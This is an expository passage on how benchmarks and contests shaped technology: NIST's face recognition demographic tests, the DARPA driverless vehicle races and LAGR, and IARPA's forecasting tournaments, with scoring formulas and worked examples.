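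The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that this evidence showed the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. The evidence does show that large gaps were avoidable in that search task. But most of the algorithms had gaps, and the best results don't protect someone when a police force or shop searches for them with a worse algorithm.

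Many critics had relied on MIT studies of software that guesses a person's gender from one photograph. Grother and colleagues pointed out that this is a different task from recognising a person, so those results could not establish a bias in face recognition. Their own study did find bias, but the largest gaps between groups were in false matches, which most reporting on bias had ignored.

NIST's scoring helps explain why developers had left such large gaps between groups. For the one-to-one ranking, NIST sets each program's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, then compares false non-match rates. This in effect required developers to limit false matches on average, but not for each group. Suppose two equally large groups have false match rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, and a program that gave both groups a rate of 1 in 2,000 would not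 rank higher for being fairer.

NIST had been giving demographic results to developers of one-to-one software since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences. Grother and his colleagues thought this might have worked in some cases, but acknowledged that a developer's main incentive in the tests was to reduce false negatives overall. They planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates.

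### Responses, and whether the gaps narrowed

Somerville and Brookline in Massachusetts, and Alameda in California, restricted government use of face recognition in 2019, before the study came out, so it can't have prompted them. Privacy SOS, a site associated with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), used NIST's findings to call for more such pauses. IBM later dropped its face recognition research, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to police. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, blamed pressure from journalists and academics for these withdrawals and complained that they left the market mainly to Chinese and Russian companies.

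The United States still has no overall federal law on how state and local police use face recognition. According to a briefing in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), at least 18 states had introduced or passed legislation in the previous five years. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses. These laws address concerns beyond error rates, and it is hard to say how much the study contributed to them.

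NIST now publishes demographic results for every one-to-one program in its continuing test. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the best and worst false match rates across five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between them. Customers can sort programs by fairness, but the main accuracy ranking is separate.

In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022), the lawyer Stewart Baker argued that recent improvements showed the disparities were largely caused by a couple of technical problems. NIST's later figures support this for only some developers. In its December 2025 slides, one search program had a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. Part of this gap arose because the test database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, but adjusting for that would still leave a roughly 60-fold difference. With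 another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

A highly accurate program can still have a large gap in false match rates between demographic groups. The slides also show results for a one-to-one program from Innovatrics, a company that Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed among the most accurate in March 2026. At a threshold meant to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall, the program's false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65.

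NIST says some developers have addressed the differences since 2019, but leading algorithms still generally distribute errors unevenly. This is weaker evidence of progress than the exact repeat of the 2013 accuracy test, because the 2019 search results came from mugshots and the 2025 results from visa-style and border photographs, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. A few programs already had no detectable gap in 2019, so a good result from one program in 2025 doesn't show that the industry as a whole has improved.

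### Scores and real use

By 2026 even a middling program was very accurate on the test. According to Biometric Update, Iris ID's software ranked 112th of more than 350 programs at comparing border photographs with one another, and it missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. Companies advertise their rankings, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did after new search results came out in August. Gerchick and Cagle (2024) object in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing* that companies and legislators use misleading test scores to justify expanding the technology. NIST sorts the accuracy leaderboard mainly by how well programs match visa photographs to border photographs, so a program's rank gives little information about how it would handle a blurred picture from a shop camera. NIST advises buyers to test their chosen program on their own images.

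The difference in image quality can have serious consequences. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, cite the case of Robert Williams, a Black man wrongfully arrested in Detroit after software misidentified him from a poor surveillance image. They also cite an independent review of the London Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

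NIST replies that it can't hold images with every possible defect, and that false matches vary between groups even in good portraits. The second point is a fair answer to the claim that bad photography causes the gaps, but it doesn't establish how programs perform in the field. The 2018 accuracy tests included webcam and surveillance-style images, but the 2019 demographic study used no surveillance video. NIST says that poor images may widen or narrow the gaps in false matches, depending on the program, and that this still needs study. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) likewise found no comprehensive evaluation by race and gender for such images.

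The tests also leave out the people who use the software. Police have traditionally set no similarity threshold, so a search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the suspect isn't in the database. In that case an officer has to reject all 50, so the officer's judgment matters more than the algorithm's false match rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that a human check may not be enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its mistakes occur on difficult cases.

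Error rates also can't determine whether a use is acceptable. If a stadium scans 50,000 visitors and one stranger in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, staff will stop about 50 innocent people, perhaps to find one or two they were looking for. Better software would reduce that number, but someone would still have to decide whether to scan the crowd. NIST doesn't consider companies' business practices in its ranking. In December 2021 the highest-ranked American company was Clearview AI, whose practices had drawn sanctions across the West, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

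NIST says its tests provide information to help agencies decide where and how to deploy face recognition. In 2019 Grother and his colleagues wrote that nobody had formally specified, for any use of biometrics, how large a demographic difference was acceptable. They suggested that a standard should weigh the consequences of errors, which range from a second try at unlocking a phone to a wrongful detention or deportation.

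## The DARPA driverless vehicle races of 2004 to 2007

DARPA held three races for vehicles that had to drive with nobody on board or at a remote control. The first two, the Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005, crossed the Mojave Desert. The third, the Urban Challenge of 2007, used the streets of a disused air base. DARPA told the desert teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could physically cover the whole course. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the winning team's account of its 2005 car, says this persuaded the team to treat the race as a software problem.

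### The desert races

DARPA offered the whole prize, 1 million dollars in 2004 and 2 million in 2005, to the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. Two hours before the 2005 start, it gave each team a file that described the course as a series of 2,935 points, with a speed limit and a corridor width (between 3 and 30 metres) for each stretch. Because the file gave the rough route, a robot mainly had to find the road within the corridor and avoid obstacles at speed.

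Of the 107 teams that registered for the March 2004 race, 15 competed. The course was 142 miles long, and no vehicle covered more than about 5% of it. According to DARPA's description, quoted in Nagle (2004), *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, the best run ended at mile 7.4, when Carnegie Mellon's robot, Sandstorm, left the course on a mountain bend and got stuck on a bank. The rubber on its front wheels caught fire, and officials shut it down by remote command.

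In the second race, in October 2005, 23 vehicles started and five finished the 132-mile course. Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm and H1ghlander also finished.

### How Stanley detected obstacles

Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof, tilted at different angles to scan the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into small squares and looked for nearby readings whose heights differed by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres, because a difference that large could be a rock or a fence post.

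The car bounced as it drove, so its software sometimes misjudged its tilt. An error of half a degree made the height of a reading 20 metres ahead wrong by about 17 centimetres, enough to make flat road look like an obstacle. On test terrain, the simple rule for detecting obstacles marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as blocked. A sensor accurate enough to prevent such errors would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

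Thrun and his colleagues noticed that the error grew with the time between two readings, because the estimate of the car's tilt drifted. They replaced the fixed rule with a probability. If two readings differ in height by $d$ and the lasers took them $\Delta t$ apart, the software treats the real difference $h$ as uncertain and reports an obstacle only when

$$P\big(|h| > \delta\big) > \alpha, \qquad h \sim N(d,\; \sigma^2 \Delta t)$$

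Here $\delta$ is the height that counts as an obstacle, $\alpha$ is the certainty required, and $\sigma^2$ sets how fast the uncertainty grows. In an invented example, two readings differ by 20 centimetres, $\delta$ is 15 centimetres and $\alpha$ is 95%.

| Time between readings | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Chance of a real step above 15 cm | Smallest measured step reported |
|---|---|---|---|
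| 0.01 seconds | 2 cm | 99% | 18 cm |
| 0.5 seconds | 14 cm | 64% | 38 cm |

The software would report the step if the lasers had measured both points almost at once, but would treat it as too doubtful to report if the measurements were half a second apart.

The team used human driving to set the thresholds. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the squares the car crossed as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. Many of the side labels were wrong, since most desert beside a road is flat, but nobody had to label the ground by hand. The program then changed one setting at a time and kept each change that made its results match the labels better. When no change helped, it tried smaller changes.

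On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of roadside ground marked as an obstacle barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the software was still reporting obstacles. These figures combine the effects of the probability test and the learned settings, so they don't show how much the learning contributed by itself.

### Teaching the camera with the lasers

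The lasers detected obstacles reliably only up to about 22 metres away, which allowed a safe speed of 25 miles per hour. After studying the 2004 course, the team thought it would need 35. A colour camera had a longer range, but no fixed description of a road's colour would work, because it changed with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens. Stanley's software therefore kept relearning it during the race:

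1. The lasers confirmed a clear patch of ground, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead.
2. The software located that patch in the camera image and summarised its colours as a few clusters, each with an average, a spread and a count of pixels.
3. If a new cluster resembled a stored one, the software merged them. Otherwise it stored the new cluster, deleting the one with the fewest pixels if the memory was full.
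4. It marked as road all pixels that were close to a stored colour and connected to the confirmed patch.

Stanley's software merged a new cluster of pixels with a stored one by averaging them, weighted by pixel count. If the stored cluster had 900 pixels with an average brightness of 100, and the new one had 100 pixels at 120, the merged average was 102. The software reduced the stored counts over time so that old views lost influence. At the qualifying event, it adapted in less than a second when Stanley drove from pavement onto grass.

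The camera affected only Stanley's speed, not its steering, because colours can change even on flat ground. When the software found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour, a speed at which the lasers were sufficient. The team also used human driving to set how much Stanley slowed after a jolt and how quickly it sped up again.

### Was the learning necessary?

Carnegie Mellon relied much more on planning the route in advance. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* reports that for the 2004 race the team mapped about 50,000 square miles around the course, and that planning software and human experts used the map to choose a safe path. Sandstorm's race still ended at mile 7.4. In 2005 the team again used its knowledge of the terrain to plan a detailed path and set speeds. In *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, Gutierrez,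 Galatali and colleagues (2005) report that the resulting routes took both robots across the desert in about seven hours, and write that "robots do not yet do this without the benefit of preplanning".

Stanley's success counts against the strongest version of that claim. Stanley's preparation took about 20 seconds on a laptop, mostly to smooth the corners in DARPA's file. But DARPA had already done much of the planning by supplying the route, the corridor and the speed limits.

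Machine learning probably affected which vehicle won more than which vehicles could finish. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, 11 minutes longer than it did. That would have been well within the ten-hour limit, but possibly behind Sandstorm. For 68% of the course, Stanley drove at speeds that the team's software had calculated beforehand from DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the turns, so better perception could not have made it faster there.

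The lasers mattered more. In the narrowest mountain pass, a bank of earth reached well into DARPA's corridor, and Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to one side of the centre line. It would probably not have finished the race if it had only followed the points. Carnegie Mellon's robots also had sensors for avoiding obstacles, so the race was between two combinations of mapping and sensing, on different vehicles.

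Testing may have mattered as much as machine learning to Stanley's win in the 2005 race. In December 2004 Stanley went about a mile between failures that required a person to take over. By July 2005 it went 20 miles, and it had no such failures in its last 418 miles before the qualifying event. Thrun and colleagues credit both machine learning and testing for the win, which seems fair.

The rules of the desert race therefore rewarded speed but did not strongly favour learning over maps, and the two hours' notice helped teams that planned. The idea of training a vehicle from human driving also predated the race. Dean Pomerleau had published work on driving with neural networks by 1991, and Stanley's team acknowledged that its labelling method resembled his.

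### LAGR, where DARPA asked for learning

In 2004 DARPA also began Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), a three-year programme that paid eight teams 2 to 3 million dollars each. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) explains that DARPA wanted robots that could learn because most off-road robots followed hand-written rules about which ground was passable and kept making the same mistakes. A National Academy report had found that off-road robots' speed over difficult terrain had only doubled in ten years.

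| | Grand Challenge, 2005 | LAGR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Each team prepared its own | DARPA supplied identical 100-kilogram robots |
| Main sensors | Any, including lasers and radar | Pairs of cameras |
| Testing | One race after qualifying runs | Monthly government tests on new courses of about 100 metres |
| Score | Time to finish | Speed compared with DARPA's baseline software |
| Reward | One prize of 2 million dollars | Further funding for every team that passed a fixed mark |

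DARPA gave every team working baseline navigation software, which the teams could replace piece by piece. Each month the teams sent in their code, and testers ran it and the baseline on government robots over the same course. A team's score was its speed divided by the baseline's, so a harder course, such as one full of bushes, did not by itself lower every team's score. Differences in score came from the software, whereas the Grand Challenge could compare only whole vehicles.

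To stay in the programme after 18 months, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% in two of three final tests. DARPA deliberately set the bar low so that teams could risk using methods that weren't yet fully developed. All eight teams passed, with speeds between 1.2 and 2.2 times the baseline. They had less reason to keep their methods secret because they were not competing for places. In the second half of the programme, DARPA suggested that the teams give NIST their best software for a combined system, according to NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*.

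The target for the second half was three times the baseline speed. Scientific American's *No Directions Required* describes the final test, in San Antonio, where DARPA hid the destination behind a dead end made of plastic barriers. A robot that could see only the usual 25 feet drove straight in and had to find its way out. Many teams' robots lacked the long-range vision to avoid this on the first run, but after two runs most had mapped the barrier and went round it. Yann LeCun, who led New York University's team, said the best systems had reached 2.5 times the baseline speed, but didn't say whether his own was among them.

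LeCun's team used a convolutional neural network to recognise distant terrain. The network learned from ground that the robot had already classified at close range using its paired cameras, much as Stanley's camera system learned from its laser data. A simpler system ran six times a second to check for obstacles within 15 feet, while the long-range system ran once a second. At the final event, LeCun sent the robot through a crowd of spectators and said it hadn't bumped anyone. The demonstration suggests that a neural network could work as part of a complete robot in 2007, but it was not scored against other methods.

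Jackel and colleagues, who ran the programme or worked on it, say that it cut the time needed to double off-road performance from ten years to less than three. The robots did improve, but not all of the improvement can be attributed to learning. *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* (Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that combined online learning with stereo vision, mapping and estimates of the robot's own movement. DARPA had also asked every team to use learning, so there were no equally well-funded teams working without it for comparison.

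LAGR is still the clearer case of DARPA steering research methods, because the agency named the kind of method it wanted and paid eight teams to work on it. Neural networks became common in driving research only after their success on ImageNet in 2012, eight years after LAGR began, and LAGR may not have caused that change.

### Safety as an entry condition

The main safety risk was that a robot would hit a person, another vehicle or a building. In the desert races, DARPA managed this risk mainly through its own staff and equipment. Each robot carried a radio receiver that let officials in a following vehicle stop it. Some of the speed limits protected those officials, roadside structures and the desert itself. Nobody rode in the robots, whereas the jets in DARPA's later air combat programme carried crew and had to follow flight safety rules.

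A robot also had to pass qualifying runs. In 2005, 43 semifinalists drove a course with 50 gates and several obstacles. Eleven completed the first run and 21 completed the fourth. Stanley was the only one to clear every gate and avoid every obstacle on all its runs, which earned it second place on the starting grid. But once the race began, only time mattered, provided the robot stayed within the course.

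The desert race rules also removed one of the hardest parts of driving, dealing with other moving vehicles. Whenever a faster robot caught up with a slower one, officials stopped the slower one so that the other could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Stanley's builders acknowledged that it could not have driven in traffic.

The Urban Challenge reintroduced traffic on 3 November 2007, when 11 robots shared the roads of the former George Air Force Base in California with one another and with cars driven by DARPA's staff. The robots had to obey California's traffic law while they merged, parked, overtook and took turns at junctions. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) describes a race of about 60 miles per robot, in which DARPA added minutes to a robot's time for dangerous driving. A driver in a chase car followed each robot and could pause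 it or switch off its engine by radio.

Six robots finished. The prizes went to Carnegie Mellon's Boss in first place, Stanford's Junior in second and Virginia Tech's Odin in third, according to Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money*.

In 2007, safety was therefore a condition of entry, and dangerous driving brought a time penalty. The penalty gave teams a reason to drive safely, but a fast robot could in principle make up the lost minutes. The chase cars also made the results harder to interpret, because officials sometimes paused a robot before it was clear whether it would have stopped by itself. Once, a robot called Ben was moving into a lane where DARPA had just paused another robot, and DARPA had to pause Ben too.

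Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots. MIT's Talos was involved in five of them, including both collisions.

### How Talos hit Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, Talos collided at low speed with Cornell's Skynet at a junction. Both cars suffered only scrapes and went on to finish. The two teams then combined their records and published a joint explanation.

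Skynet had reached the junction first. Its software drew the lane by joining DARPA's GPS points with straight edges, and on this sharp turn concrete barriers filled much of the lane it drew. Small errors in the barriers' measured positions repeatedly made the path appear blocked, so the car kept braking. Then the software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object and created an obstacle that didn't exist. The false obstacle lasted about two seconds, which was long enough to trigger a recovery routine, and Skynet backed up.

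Talos arrived behind Skynet's chase car and should have queued there. But a mapping bug had made the lane 3 metres too wide, so Talos passed the chase car on the left and then tried to pass Skynet as well. Its software classed an object as moving only if it travelled faster than 3 metres per second. Skynet was stationary, and when it started forward again it moved at only about half that speed. Talos's software therefore treated it as a cluster of fixed objects, like a wall, and did not predict where it would go.

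Skynet's software was ignoring Talos too. Talos was outside the lane the software had drawn, and Skynet's side-facing lasers could not measure its speed. As Skynet moved forward, Talos turned right across its front to line up with the lane beyond. About half a second before the impact, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe path. Its emergency routine was designed to brake while keeping the last planned steering, and that steering led into Skynet. DARPA's pause came 0.4 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it.

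The lane bug was an ordinary programming error, but Fletcher and colleagues regard most of the other causes as hard trade-offs. If MIT had set a lower speed threshold, its software would have classified more walls and buildings as moving cars, because the visible part of a fixed object shifts as a robot drives past. Cornell's software handled the same uncertainty by estimating which readings belonged together, and when those estimates were wrong, it reported obstacles that weren't there.

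DARPA's tests had also influenced the cars' behaviour. One qualifying test required them to merge into heavy traffic beside concrete barriers, so the teams tuned them to get inside their lane quickly. At the junction, where the road was one-way and no traffic was approaching, this tuning drew both cars towards the same space and contributed to the accident. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that in an emergency the software should prioritise avoiding a crash over staying within lane boundaries.

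The teams could reconstruct the collision because their software kept explicit maps, object lists and planned paths. This interpretability was very useful, though DARPA gave no points for it. At another junction, a reporter for Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* saw Cornell's car pull out around stopped vehicles and freeze. The reporter guessed that the car had taken them for obstacles. Fletcher and colleagues, apparently describing the same incident, explain that the rules allowed the car to pass after a long wait, and that DARPA had paused it because another robot was coming the other way.

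### From the races to driverless taxis

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009. The project, which became Waymo, recruited his colleague Mike Montemerlo, as well as Chris Urmson, who had helped plan Carnegie Mellon's desert routes and had been technical leader of the team behind Boss. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Bryan Salesky, another engineer from Boss, co-founded the driverless car company Argo AI.

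Google's early cars used the same kind of scanner as Talos and Skynet, a rotating 64-laser unit made by Velodyne, whose founder had entered the desert races. Google also mapped the roads in detail in advance, as Carnegie Mellon had, so that approach lasted at least as well as Stanley's.

Companies that DARPA wasn't paying hired the competitors and continued the work for years, which is good evidence that the races influenced the industry. It is weaker evidence that the races changed people's methods. Cars had already driven themselves in experiments on public roads in the 1990s, and Talos and Skynet combined statistical estimates of their surroundings with much hand-designed behaviour. The races brought together people who could build a whole working vehicle, and gave investors a reason to believe them. Cheaper computers and sensors might have produced a similar industry without DARPA, though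 probably later.

In 2025 and 2026 companies published safety evidence that the races did not require. Waymo compared its crash rates over tens of millions of driverless miles with estimates for human drivers, and Aurora published the structure of its safety case, an organised argument that its trucks are safe enough to operate. The 11 robots of the Urban Challenge could have driven at most 660 miles in total. Even 660 miles without an injury would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the injury rate was no worse than about one every 220 miles.

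## IARPA forecasting tournaments

In June 2010 IARPA invited researchers to find better ways of forecasting political and economic events. It already thought that a crowd's combined forecast often beats a single expert's. According to Route Fifty's *Spymasters in search of forecasting software to enhance intell analysis* (2010), the agency said nobody had yet worked out how best to combine forecasts using information about the forecasters, such as their past performance and aversion to risk. IARPA paid for that research through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which held tournaments from 2011 to 2015.

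### The tournament and its score

Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and chose how to combine their forecasts. The intelligence agencies set about 100 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Each team sent its probabilities for the open questions to an independent evaluator every day. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

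The teams also competed against a control group, whose forecasts the organisers simply averaged. According to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the objective was to beat such averages by more than 50%.

The evaluator scored forecasts with the Brier score, introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. Its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The tournament's version added the squared difference for the opposite outcome, so scores ran from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). A forecaster who says 90% scores $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02$ if the event occurs and 1.62 if it doesn't.

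Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but states $q$. The score she should expect is

$$2\big[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\big] = 2(q-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)$$

She can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if she states what she believes. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the numbers are:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
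|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The Brier score has to square the gap between forecast and outcome, because if the evaluator added up plain gaps, a forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain. Even with squaring, honest forecasts are the best strategy only for someone who wants a good average score. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts.

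### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail the experiments the team ran on its own volunteers. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and received a flat $150 for the first year, however accurate they were.

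That year the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different training and working conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others learned to imagine more possible futures, and a third group had no training. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25.

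The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life.

| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1, alone but shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Working in teams helped forecasters more than training did, but even a 45-minute course in probability had a measurable effect months later. Imagining more possible futures also helped, though less than the course.

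For the second year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, 60 people it called superforecasters, in five teams of 12. Their score in the same two-week period was 0.19. Some experts had expected them to fall back towards the average as their luck ran out, but they showed no sign of doing so.

The comparison was not randomised, however. The superforecasters had talent, talented colleagues and a flattering title, and they worked hard, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Forecasting Tournaments* that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the title.

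### Pushing the average away from 50%

The project's best algorithm gave more weight to some forecasters than others and discounted old forecasts. It then "extremized" the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. With a pooled probability $p$ and a factor $a$, a standard formula is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

If $a = 2$, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%, 20% becomes 6%, and 50% stays the same. In the government case study's example, the algorithm raises 70% to 90%, which would require $a$ to be about 2.6.

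One reason to be more confident than the crowd's average, given in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average towards the middle. The other usual reason is that forecasters know different things. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour. Each forecasts 70%, so their average is also 70%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%, which is what the formula gives with $a = 2$. But if both people had found the same clue, the right forecast would still be 70%.

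The right factor therefore depends on how much the forecasters' knowledge overlaps, which is hard to observe. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, reduced the problem to one adjustable number and used forecasts from more than 1,300 people. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* acknowledges that the method has worked well in practice but criticizes it because someone has to choose that number.

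Extremizing moves a forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the score by 0.16 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.64 if it doesn't, so the change improves the average score only if such events happen more than 80% of the time. An expert interviewed for AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* suspected that extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke.

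### How large was the win?

Accounts of the margin differ. Tetlock and colleagues say the project's best algorithms beat the control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The book *Superforecasting*, as quoted in an AI Impacts blog post, gives a margin over the control group of 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and margins of 30% to 70% over university rivals. In the government case study, the margin over the benchmark is about 70% after two years.

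The figures probably differ partly because they use different years. The comparison group may also differ, since Tetlock and colleagues describe it as untrained forecasters randomly assigned to work alone, while the case study mentions only a benchmark group. But every figure is above IARPA's 50% target.

According to AI Impacts, the project also did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, in which analysts with access to secrets traded bets on events. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%. The project's score came from its best method of combining survey answers, so some of the gap may be due to the method rather than the forecasters.

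### What the task selected for

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* asked for better ways to elicit, combine and present people's judgments, so a machine working alone could hardly have won the tournament. Algorithms mattered as a way of processing those judgments. Tetlock and colleagues attribute about 10% of the project's advantage to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, put the gains from training and from teams or markets at about 10% each, and credit the pooling algorithm with another 35%. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added up, but the algorithm seems to have made the largest single contribution, though it helped superforecasters much less than ordinary volunteers.

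The format also favoured teams that could manage many volunteers. Forecasting took about an hour a week, and four of the five teams struggled to find and keep enough people. The Good Judgment Project may therefore have led partly because it kept its volunteers interested, a skill that a contest using a fixed set of human forecasts would not have measured.

ACE probably did more to establish these methods than to invent them. Researchers had been adjusting average forecasts towards the extremes since at least 1978, and the wisdom of crowds is an even older idea. The elite teams were newer and more controversial. According to Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, IARPA ended the competition after two years and kept only the winner. That may have been a sensible use of money, but it gave rival methods no chance to catch up in the program's last two years.

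Tetlock and colleagues warn that the team that wins such a tournament may not contribute the most to science. One losing team, for example, found a way to tell which forecasters were improving a group's accuracy and which were free-riding. In 2017 IARPA released millions of the project's forecasts, so researchers it had never funded could test their own methods on them.

### People and machines together

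IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, did ask for machine forecasts. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock explain that geopolitics is hard for algorithms because much of the evidence is difficult to express in numbers and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. Some of the competition's questions suited algorithms better than others. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) cites one about how much crude oil Venezuela would produce in October 2019 and another about whether a G7 country would attack Syria before December 2018. A statistical model can extend a series of monthly oil figures, but there is much less usable data for predicting an attack.

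The last two teams were Raytheon BBN, successor to the contractor in the early speech contests, and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Ward and Galstyan, 2024) describes the institute's system, SAGE. Its users could consult a machine forecast before giving their own. The software then combined the human and machine forecasts, weighting them partly by assessed skill and correcting for overconfidence. The results cover 1,085 users and 398 questions.

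Showing people a machine's forecast gives them a reasonable starting point. But if the model is wrong, many people may make the same mistake, and averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they share.

IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports that the programme ended in May 2020 with forecasts 10% more accurate than its baseline, the state of the art for human-only systems. ACE's margin was far larger, but it was measured against a plain average, which is easier to beat. The 10% figure doesn't show how well the machines would have done alone.

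Alongside this programme, IARPA ran a public prize contest, the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge. IARPA gave entrants a live stream of human forecasts to use with other data, so even those who wrote only software could build on human judgment. It based the prizes on how early and how accurately entrants forecast.

### Calibration and reasons

Misleading forecasts do harm when people act on them. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a planned landing in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, he believed the vague wording contributed to the Bay of Pigs blunder.

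ACE avoided this problem by requiring numbers, and the Brier score penalised poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. (The 1992 handwriting contest credited uncertainty in another way, by letting programs decline to read a character.) The single-gap version of the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

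Here $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts have a probability of $f_k$, $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of those events that happen, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all events that happen. The first part is the calibration error. The second part, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The third part depends only on the questions.

Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, and one forecaster says 30% every time. Another says 50% for half the events, of which 25 happen, and 10% for the rest, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second a better score of 0.17, because only the second has any resolution. Good calibration makes a forecast safer to rely on without making it informative.

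The project's volunteers were well calibrated overall and only slightly overconfident. The main exception was forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened, which were right only about 70% of the time. Training reduced the overconfidence.

Forecasters' reasons did not count toward the official score, so a correct forecast earned the same credit whether its author had a good argument or a lucky guess. Sharing reasons may still have helped, since team members who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate. Pooling also makes forecasts harder to interpret. If an algorithm turns an average of 70% into 90%, perhaps none of the forecasters believed 90%, so none can explain it.

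IARPA dealt with reasoning in a separate programme, CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation). Its teams built online tools that helped groups set out evidence and arguments in written reports. Evaluators rated the quality of the reasoning, which they could do without waiting for outcomes. But people may give high ratings to reasoning that merely sounds convincing, a risk that outcome-based scoring avoids.

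### Rare and distant events

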